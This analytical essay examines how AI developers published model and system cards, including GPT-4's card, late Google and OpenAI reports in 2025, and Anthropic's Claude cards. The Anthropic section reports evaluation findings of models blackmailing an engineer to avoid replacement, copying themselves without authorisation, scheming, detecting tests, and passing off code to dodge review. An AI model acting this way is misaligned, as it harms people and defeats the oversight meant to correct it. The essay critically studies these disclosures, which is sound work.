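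OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the questions and answers, since they could help the people it was worried about, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of questions or testers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gave much more detail about a similar risk. One red-teamer connected GPT-4-early to five tools, including a literature search and a planner for chemical synthesis, and used them to find purchasable alternatives to a leukemia drug. The card lists the tools and includes the prompt. OpenAI also reported that a supplier required a laboratory address for one order and then delivered it to the tester's home.

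### What the technical report withheld

OpenAI also included the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where it fills more than half of the 98 pages. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *GPT-4* found it confusing that OpenAI had published the card both separately and inside the report. The report is much more open about the model's dangers, which the card covers in dozens of pages, than about how OpenAI built the model, which is covered in a section of only a few sentences.

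OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. It withheld further details about the architecture, including the model's size, and about the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share more details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

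The secrecy also affects the report's main technical result. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from much smaller models. It fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But the chart measures compute in units of GPT-4's own total, so readers can see that the curve fits without learning how much computing power GPT-4 needed.

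OpenAI could publish details it withheld for competitive reasons once those details lost their commercial value, but it might have to keep details secret for longer if they made dangerous models easier to build. It did not say which details it withheld for which reason, so outsiders could not judge whether the hardware, for example, was a safety matter at all.

In the system card, OpenAI worried that releasing GPT-4 would push other companies to hurry at the expense of safety. It had asked forecasters how to reduce that risk, and their suggestions included delaying the release by another six months and announcing it more quietly. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not take the additional delay.

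Critics object that a company can be very open about risks and still decide what outsiders can check. Samadi warns that such documents can let a developer set the terms on which others judge its claims. OpenAI did state openly that it was withholding information, so NTIA's later complaint about unexplained gaps applies less to GPT-4 than to cards that omit a subject without saying so.

According to the card, OpenAI had filtered the training data to reduce the amount of erotic text, a detail the report leaves out. *OpenAI*, a scoresheet on the company's disclosures from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives GPT-4 a point for data curation because of that part of the card. This seems generous, since the question was whether the developer had disclosed its curation methods for all data sources.

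### Compared with the 2019 format

The table sets the GPT-4 card, and the technical report where it adds something, against the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed.

| Section of the 2019 card | What OpenAI published for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, general type and two named versions; size and architecture withheld |
| Intended use | No separate section; prohibited uses include law enforcement decisions and legal or health advice |
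| Factors | No list; remarks on language and demographic groups |
| Metrics | Rates of toxic, disallowed and false answers |
| Evaluation data | Some public test sets, along with internal ones that readers cannot inspect |
| Training data | General sources and one filter; no description of the dataset |
| Quantitative analyses | Scores by language in the report; no error rates by gender, age or race in the card |
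| Ethical considerations | Most of the card |
| Caveats and recommendations | Limits of the tests, and advice to other developers |

One of the nine sections proposed in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) took up nearly all of the GPT-4 system card. The analysis of performance across groups of people, which the 2019 paper treated as essential, had almost disappeared. OpenAI discussed bias mostly through examples. It wrote that anyone using GPT-4 to help allocate jobs or other resources would need to evaluate its performance carefully across groups, and it left that evaluation to them.

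A general-purpose chatbot is harder to test in this way than a smile detector, because it has no single task and no fixed set of right answers to count errors against. OpenAI therefore could not simply fill in the old table, but it could have chosen some common tasks, such as grading essays or summarising job applications, and compared the results when only the name or dialect changed.

### The first cards that followed

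OpenAI followed the new format most closely. Its DALL·E 3 card of October 2023 repeats the footnote about model cards and system cards, and OpenAI says the card covers expert red-teaming, evaluations of key risks and measures to reduce them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists further system cards for GPT-4V in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI again thanks its red-teamers by name.

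The list of risks changed more than the method. According to Samadi, OpenAI rated GPT-4o on cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy under its safety framework. It would not deploy a model that still had a high rating in any of these categories after safeguards. The GPT-4 card had described risks without any such threshold, so none of its findings could formally block the release.

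Other developers kept the name "model card" but adopted parts of the system card's content. Google included model cards in its technical reports on PaLM 2 (May 2023) and Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), with headings similar to those in the 2019 proposal. Anthropic published model cards for Claude 2 (July 2023) and Claude 3 (March 2024). The Claude 3 card starts with intended uses and training data, like a card in the 2019 format, and later covers autonomous replication, biological risks and cyberattacks, all of which OpenAI had examined for GPT-4.

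Meta publishes model cards for some products and system cards for others. Its model card for Llama 3 (April 2024) covers intended use and weapons and cybersecurity risks. It also includes the hours of chip time used for training, the kind of figure OpenAI had withheld. Meta's *System cards* page still has the explanation of Instagram's feed, alongside newer cards on systems that generate text and images.

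## Missing and late cards at Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025

By early 2025, the big American developers usually published some kind of card with a major model, and people complained when one was missing. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one that March, the newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta published system cards. Such complaints are evidence of a disclosure norm, and the companies' replies help to show which releases it covered.

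### What the companies had promised

Critics could quote written promises that seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, made in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, the results of adversarial testing, important limits on what the model was suitable for, and the model's effects on societal risks such as bias. Companies could leave out details about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

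The words "within scope" excluded most models, because the promises applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else already released. Read literally, the promises required no report for a model that only equalled the best one available. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

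In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Google and OpenAI signed again, and so did Elon Musk's company xAI, which had not been one of the seven at the White House. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has three relevant passages:

- The companies would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
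- Under paragraph VII, they would "provide public transparency" about how they assess and manage risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share what they could not publish with trusted parties such as their home governments.
- Under paragraph VIII, they would explain "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks.

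The Seoul promises covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so they now applied to a model that only equalled the best. Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 that included a similar promise to report publicly (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text set a deadline for reporting on a new model or defined when a model counts as released. The Seoul signatories did promise to assess risks before deployment. A company could therefore test a model, release it, publish the results weeks later and still claim to have kept its promises.

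### Four releases

| Model | Release | First card or safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 22 days later | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 22 days later | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | None by August 29, according to TIME | None reported |

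Deep Research searches the web and writes reports on what it finds. TIME, which counted the 22 days, called it a tool, while Nolan and Kahn called it a model. The difference could matter because the White House promise was to report on "model public releases", and a company might argue that a new tool built on a model does not need its own report. OpenAI eventually published a system card for Deep Research, so it evidently thought the tool deserved one.

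xAI's case is harder to judge. TIME reported on August 29 that the company had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4. That may be wrong, because xAI's model card for Grok 4 appears to bear the date August 20. Even then, the card would have come at least 20 days after the release. TIME's article includes no explanation from xAI. Of the two sets of promises, only the Seoul one applied to the company, and it had no deadline.

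Google's delay drew the most criticism. The company had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so Nolan and Kahn thought the White House promises almost certainly covered it. On April 2, a spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming".

Two weeks later, Google published a short first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), promising that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that a detailed technical report would follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, who called the documentation "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, but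 said it might have finished them and now be withholding results until a model reached all its users. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

Thirty-four days after the release, on April 28, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included test results for dangerous capabilities. A longer report appeared in late June.

Part of the delay may come from how Google schedules its tests. Google explained in its May 9 update to the card that it tests for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability. For each danger, it defines a critical capability level, at which a model without safeguards could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and sets an alert threshold well below that level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will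 stay under the critical level.

Google had therefore relied on its tests of Gemini 2.0 for confidence about Gemini 2.5, without new results. When Google tested 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, and planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. Readers of a safety report want to know about such findings, but Google offered the model to hundreds of millions of people before publishing any results on dangerous capabilities.

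Google's procedure might be a reasonable way to manage risk, but it fits badly with a promise to report on each new release, because the tests follow a different schedule from the releases.

### Google's "experimental" release

On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the model was an experimental release, available in a limited way to collect feedback. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model was ready for production. TIME noted that Google had opened the model to all its free users only days earlier, saying it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

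Google had some reason to wait, because a model may change after an experimental release and an early card can go out of date quickly, but it could have published the results for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. The May 9 card lists that version and a new one dated May 6 in adjacent columns, with scores of 70.4 percent and 75.6 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Google also promised to update its cards "from time-to-time", which shows that it did not regard a card as final.

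The "experimental" label is a poor basis for deciding which models need a card, because the company chooses the label and could therefore decide for itself whether a card is required. In the April card, Google called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In May it gave that name to the newer version and renamed the older one "Experimental (03-25)".

An experimental model may also never get a card. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only". Some of the model's test results later appeared in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as a comparison.

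The dispute reached British politics on August 29, 2025, when the activist group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. Sixty members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The number of signatories later rose to 63.

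In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and rejected the experimental label. A model that anyone on the internet can use, they argued, "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to do three things:

1. Define deployment as the point when the public can use a model.
2. Publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models.
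3. State, for each release, which government bodies and other outsiders tested the model and when.

The first two requests would fill the gaps in the Seoul text, which neither defined deployment nor set a deadline. The signatories had good reason to find Google's behaviour contrary to the purpose of the promises, but because of those gaps it is harder to show that publishing a card 22 days after release broke their wording. The signatories had a stronger case under paragraph VIII, which covers the role of outsiders.

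The letter is also weak evidence that Google behaved worse than its competitors. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

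Google's May 9 card includes the scores needed to check this. Google took the results for competing models from their developers or from public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.4% | 18.8% | 20.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54.6% | 63.8% | 69.1% |

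GPT-4.1 was well behind on all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so the new model was not "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it probably did not match the most advanced models either. OpenAI therefore seems not to have broken its White House or Seoul promises.

People criticised OpenAI for not publishing a report on GPT-4.1, even though it had probably never promised one. This makes GPT-4.1 the best evidence here that people had come to expect more disclosure than companies had promised. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, critics could point to a promise Google had made.

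Kahn and Nolan explained why someone might want a safety report on GPT-4.1. OpenAI had advertised the model as more capable than GPT-4o, and its safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have withheld that model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with the best models available rather than with GPT-4o, as Kahn and Nolan did.

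The second comparison is more useful for judging danger, because what a model can help someone do depends on its own abilities, which do not shrink when a stronger model comes out. As the frontier advances, the White House definition exempts models that would have needed a report a year earlier. The exemption does save developers from writing a long report on every minor model, but a short card could cover those.

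A model's safeguards can also get worse while its abilities improve. After OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, researchers at SplxAI, a red-teaming company, decided to test it. CyberScoop reported that they found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI's argument about benchmark scores does not address this finding, although SplxAI sells this kind of testing and so benefits from alarming results.

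### Information given out later or elsewhere

OpenAI (for Deep Research) and Google (for Gemini 2.5 Pro) also defended themselves by saying that they had done the tests but had not yet published the results. Testing a model before release probably does more for safety than publishing on time, but outsiders cannot confirm that a company did the tests, or judge how good they were, until it publishes something.

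Google said little about who outside the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, Google did not answer. The April 28 card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. In the May 9 card's section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, Google said it was reporting only its internal evaluations.

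In August, in response to the parliamentarians' letter, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the company as saying that its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the institute. But according to TIME, Google gave the institute access only after the release on March 25. The institute therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model, although a reader of the statement might easily assume that it had.

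Under Paragraph VIII, companies should explain the part outsiders play, but not necessarily in a card. Google could argue that a statement to a magazine was enough. This seems a weak way to keep the promise, since the information came five months after the release and only after journalists had asked more than once.

Bankston worried that Google's plan to publish a detailed report "once per model family" might leave out versions trained further for special purposes, such as programming or cybersecurity. These versions can behave quite differently from the original model.

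### What changed afterwards

OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day it released the model in August 2025, according to TIME. Google's list of model cards has also grown. By November 2026 it had 16 Gemini entries dated that year, including small and audio models that the companies' promises to the White House would hardly have covered.

The list is less useful for checking whether cards came out on time, because it gives only the date of the latest update for Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, so readers can't tell from the list that its first card was 22 days late. Likewise, the card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, 2026, could have come out with the model or after it. The list also provides no evidence of how other developers behaved in 2026.

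Critics can hold Chinese developers to fewer promises. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* in Seoul, and DeepSeek was not among them. The UK government added more companies to its page on the commitments in February 2025. If a developer never signed, critics can only argue that publishing a card is common practice.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can have a card on Hugging Face from the first day, but that card may not include any safety results. Meta published a card for Llama 4, its open-weight model of April 2025, and safety researchers criticised the card for being short and vague.

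Some critics concluded from 2025 mainly that promises were not enough. Miller called for "real regulation", and Bankston wanted lawmakers to enforce transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk". In Britain, Peter Kyle said while campaigning in 2024 that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

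The companies intended their 2023 White House promises to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They did not specify whether a state law would count. Now that California's SB 53 is in force, a company could argue that the promises have expired, at least where the law covers the same issues.

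## Anthropic's Claude system cards, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. Willison (2025) noted that the card was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous model. Fortune (2025) pointed out that some other leading AI companies had launched models without a full safety report.

Anthropic's system cards kept getting longer. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, had 244 pages, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). In June, Anthropic published a joint card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without certain safeguards. The joint card had 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. These cards are the strongest evidence that a developer can change the format it inherited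 from GPT-4.

### What grew and what disappeared

The contents lists show where the extra pages went. The figures below are approximate lengths in pages.

| Subject | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk thresholds | 37, including cyberattacks | 31 | 42 |
| Cyberattacks | No separate chapter | 7 | 12 |
| Harmful requests and bias | 8 | 10 | 18 |
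| Safety when acting as an agent | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Alignment | 30 | 91 | 119 |
| Reward hacking | 13 | Part of alignment | No separate chapter |
| Model welfare | 22 | 39 | 34 |
| General capabilities | No separate chapter | 15 | 56 |
| Staff impressions | None | 20 | None |

By June 2026, the alignment chapter alone was about as long as the whole Opus 4 card. The general capabilities chapter accounts for more than a quarter of the growth between the Opus 4 and Fable 5 cards. It is mostly benchmark scores in fields such as programming, finance and healthcare, and these scores help to sell the model as well as describe it.

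Anthropic also rearranged the cards to suit each release. Because it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, it moved the tests of ordinary conversations to an appendix. The tests returned to the main text when Fable 5 went on general release. The "Impressions" chapter, a collection of striking outputs chosen by staff, appeared for Mythos Preview and was gone two months later. Anthropic acknowledged in that card's changelog that one quote in the chapter came from a different model.

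Some omissions in the later cards are easier to miss. The Opus 4 card has a section on carbon footprint, though it gives no figures, and the two 2026 cards in the table have no such section. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it always includes a section on its release decision, but the June card has no section with that title. The closest equivalent describes how the company assesses risk.

The description of the training data also became less specific. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave a cut-off date of March 2025 for its web data and listed other sources, including paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. For Fable 5, Anthropic mentioned only public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Mowshowitz skips this part of the cards when he reviews them. His review *Claude Opus 5* explains that the introduction is "unchanged"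 as usual.

The order of subjects seems to have settled since June. The executive summary of the September card for Opus 5.5 begins with risk thresholds, cyberattacks, safeguards and agents, as the Fable 5 summary does.

### What the new chapters measure

An alignment assessment examines how a model behaves when its instructions, its apparent goals and its users' interests conflict. Anthropic called its assessment of Opus 4 a "first-time pilot". Staff interviewed the model, tested it in staged situations, reviewed its behaviour during training and looked at how people had used it in trials. They found little sign of systematic deception. They did find some alarming behaviour in extreme scenarios, but concluded that it did not amount to a major new risk.

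Anthropic later used such an assessment to make a decision about internal use. Before letting its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems, a step it had never taken before. The system card calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained, but warns that its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because the model was so capable. Anthropic added that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

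All these tests share a weakness, because a model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. The Opus 4 card has about a page on this, while the Fable 5 card has roughly 14 pages on whether the model recognises evaluations and another 11 on whether it thinks about the program or person grading its work. Anthropic reports that both kinds of awareness were significant and that the model did not always put them into words. The model thought about graders more often as training progressed, but less often in deployment settings.

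If a model does not mention that it suspects a test, researchers can look for signs of suspicion using interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns associated with being tested, then suppressed them to see how the model's behaviour changed. They used similar methods to study reckless actions and concluded that Mythos 5 was aware that it was overstepping while it did so. The pilot assessment for Opus 4 had used few such tools. Interpretability findings are harder for outsiders to check than benchmark scores because repeating the work requires access to the model's internals.

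Model welfare concerns whether a model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic says it remains deeply uncertain about this. For Opus 4, it studied which tasks the model preferred and what happened when copies of it talked to each other. For Mythos Preview, it added measurements of internal patterns linked to emotions, and outside assessments by the research organisation Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist. The psychiatrist's assessment fills about three pages, but Ars Technica made it the focus of its headline.

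None of the new chapters brings back the disaggregated evaluation that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. The Fable 5 card has about two pages on a standard test for discriminatory bias and four on performance in different languages.

### The blackmail scenario

The best-known result from any Claude system card takes up three paragraphs on page 28 of the Opus 4 card. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told the model in its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

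Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier models attempted blackmail less often.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways of keeping itself in operation, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. To elicit blackmail, Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The 84 percent is therefore the rate at which Opus 4 chose blackmail when given only those two options and a prompt that encouraged it to think about its own goals, not an estimate of how often it would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes such extreme actions as rare and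 difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models.

The scenario still revealed something important, because nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email would want to know that the agent might consider it. But the three paragraphs leave out several details that would help readers interpret the result:

- the number of runs behind the 84 percent
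- the rate when the new system had different values
- the rates for earlier models, which Anthropic describes only as "noticeable"
- the rate without the instruction about long-term consequences

The last of these would show how much of the behaviour came from the prompt. Anthropic had room for such details and gave more of them for less surprising tests. For simple harmful requests, it says it used tens of thousands of prompts per model and reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43 percent of the time, plus or minus 0.30 percentage points.

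News reports treated the caveats differently. Fortune said in its opening lines that the test was fictional, and later called it "highly contrived" and explained that the model had been denied ethical options. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) described the emails as fictional. The headline of Notebookcheck's *Anthropic's Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail* gave the rate as 84 percent of "self-preservation tests", which is too broad because the figure comes from one version of one scenario. In another self-preservation test, Anthropic saw Opus 4 make unauthorised copies of itself in only a few instances.

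Anthropic was more worried about early versions of Opus 4 obeying harmful system prompts, even to the point of planning terrorist attacks. It wrote that many of its most concerning findings were of this kind. The company addressed the problem partly by restoring a training dataset it had accidentally left out. Fortune covered the blackmail first and then mentioned this problem.

In August 2025, after the headlines, Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 still included about two pages on "agentic misalignment", meaning harmful behaviour by a model acting as an agent.

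### How Anthropic decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, bases the safeguards a model must have on its dangerous capabilities. For Opus 4, one internal team tested the model, another criticised the first team's report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards were required.

Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards in its framework, ASL-3, to Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It did not claim that the model had reached the threshold for helping with weapons that would require this level, but it could not rule this out. Axios reported the decision as a sign of how powerful Anthropic considered the model, which makes Anthropic's assessment sound more certain than it was.

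By 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could help with known weapons, and one with CB-2 capabilities could help with new ones. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The executive summary argues the second point in three steps:

1. Across all the evaluations, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier.
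2. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them.
3. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts.

Test scores can support the first step, since it is reasonable to treat two models alike if they get similar scores. The Fable 5 card lists automated tests Anthropic uses for CB-2, such as designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered versions of a virus's outer shell will still package genetic material.

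The second and third steps depend much more on judgement. Someone has to decide which weaknesses are serious enough to disqualify a model, how many must remain, and whether a model that makes these mistakes could still replace an expert if a skilled person corrected it. The summary does not name the weaknesses, and its use of "several" means Opus 5.5 may have improved on others. Earlier cards suggest what the weaknesses might be. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's explanation for Opus 5 was that the model wasted effort checking its own work and made tasks more elaborate than necessary.

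Comparing each new model with the last one could miss a series of small improvements that together carry the models across the threshold, because no single card would show a large change. The comparison also depends on the earlier ruling being right, and Anthropic had been less sure about that class of models. In June, it called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

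That sentence is striking because Anthropic had recently changed the definition. In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had changed the threshold from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for scarce human expertise, which he considered strictly harder to reach. Under the old wording as he described it, the June finding would have been close to an admission that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

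Anthropic could reply that most groups can't develop a new pathogen because they lack access to rare experts, so this is the right thing to measure. Mowshowitz rejects that explanation and doubts that expertise is the only bottleneck. He also complains that the card called the change a clarification while the policy called it a revision. This second complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on any view about biology, and anyone comparing two cards needs to know when the meaning of "not reached" has changed.

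Even if the company's ruling on CB-2 was wrong, the biological safeguards that Opus 5.5 shares with Fable 5 would still keep most users from accessing the dangerous capability.

The ruling on AI research is similar. Anthropic supported it by writing that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Writing about the Opus 5 card, Mowshowitz had complained that the tests in this area were "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. He thought Anthropic was going on "vibes". Examples of the model's mistakes can partly replace such tests. The Fable 5 card, for instance, describes the model trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. But Anthropic picks the examples, and readers cannot tell from them how often the model makes such mistakes.

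METR (2026), one of the outside testers of Opus 5.5, published its contribution to the card on its own website, with a note on how it did the work. It tested the model on five tasks over ten business days, under an unpaid agreement. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The findings can still support Anthropic's view of the model's abilities.

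### Shorter documents from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have not matched this growth. The alignment chapter in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is shorter than Anthropic's pilot assessment of Opus 4 and about a fifth as long as the alignment chapter in the Fable 5 card. Google's entire card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 pages, shorter than OpenAI's alignment chapter.

Reviewers can still reach firm conclusions from shorter documents. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was unlikely to pose big new risks and that its alignment seemed similar to that of earlier models.

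The reports differ in length, but all three companies test their models against thresholds they set themselves. OpenAI published its GPT-5 report on the day it released the model, as Anthropic usually does with its cards.

### What Anthropic still controls

Anthropic writes the cards, chooses which results to include and normally publishes each card when it releases the model. The Opus 4 card includes an unfavorable outside assessment. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early version of the model, and Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against using that version, even inside Anthropic.

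Anthropic then explained that the early version had been much too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had since largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version, so the card's outside warning covered only a model that readers could not use. Anthropic relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to conclude that the released model behaved about as well as others on the market.

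The timing differed for Mythos Preview, the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. This reversed the order critics had objected to with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders had two months to study the card before a model of this class, Fable 5, became available to the public. The Opus 5.5 card and launch announcement are both dated September 22, 2026, so the public had no time to object before the release.

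Anthropic also decides how to present the results. The opening summary of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model achieved the best scores to date on the company's automated test of alignment, and adds only that the testing "still has limits". The system card includes unwelcome findings that the shorter document leaves out. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations, and gave slightly more harmful answers to single requests, mainly about illegal drugs.

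### Whether longer cards help readers

The extra length helps specialists, who can look up a particular test, compare it with the previous card and notice when a definition has changed. Mowshowitz's objection to the CB-2 threshold came from this kind of reading. Longer cards can also include more statements that others can later hold the company to.

Most people will not read 319 pages, so a mistake in the summary can matter more than one in the body. The Fable 5 card initially listed the alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the chapter on risk thresholds. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" 16 days after publication. The difference between the two ratings is meaningful in Anthropic's system. Anthropic rated the risk for Opus 5.5 "low" and referred readers to its *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning, so even a very long card may not contain the full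 argument.

Anthropic also publishes short summaries of selected safety tests for people who don't want to read the whole card. The summaries make the results easier to find, but Anthropic is again choosing which results to include.

A longer card does not necessarily make individual findings easier to check. The Opus 4 card could have reported the number of blackmail runs, and the results without the instruction about long-term consequences, in a few more lines. A shorter card that gave the number of attempts, the exact version tested and the comparison rates for every major finding would be more useful to most readers than another fifty pages of benchmark scores.

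## What outside researchers find when they score the cards

Several groups of researchers have scored model and system cards against checklists. For the largest developers, the results give little support to one of critics' two main complaints, that developers fill the cards with benchmark scores and neglect safety. They give much more support to the other, that the safety results are selective summaries which outsiders cannot check.

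### Which subjects the cards cover

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, contains two studies. In one, the researchers sorted the contents of 100 Hugging Face cards into 11 categories and marked each category as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing requirements. About 65 percent had something on safety evaluation, about 60 percent on bias and about 20 percent on interpretability, which few people who upload a model to Hugging Face have any reason to study. The researchers write that safety-critical categories "often fall below 50%", but interpretability is the only category for which they give a figure that low.

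Many of the cards mentioned safety or bias, but few went into detail. The cards were also hard to compare because they used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage.

The researchers chose this sample to look beyond frontier developers, so the percentages do not describe system cards. When they read the documents for five frontier models, they found extensive safety sections in those for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's later card for Fable 5, the alignment chapter is about twice as long as the general capabilities chapter.

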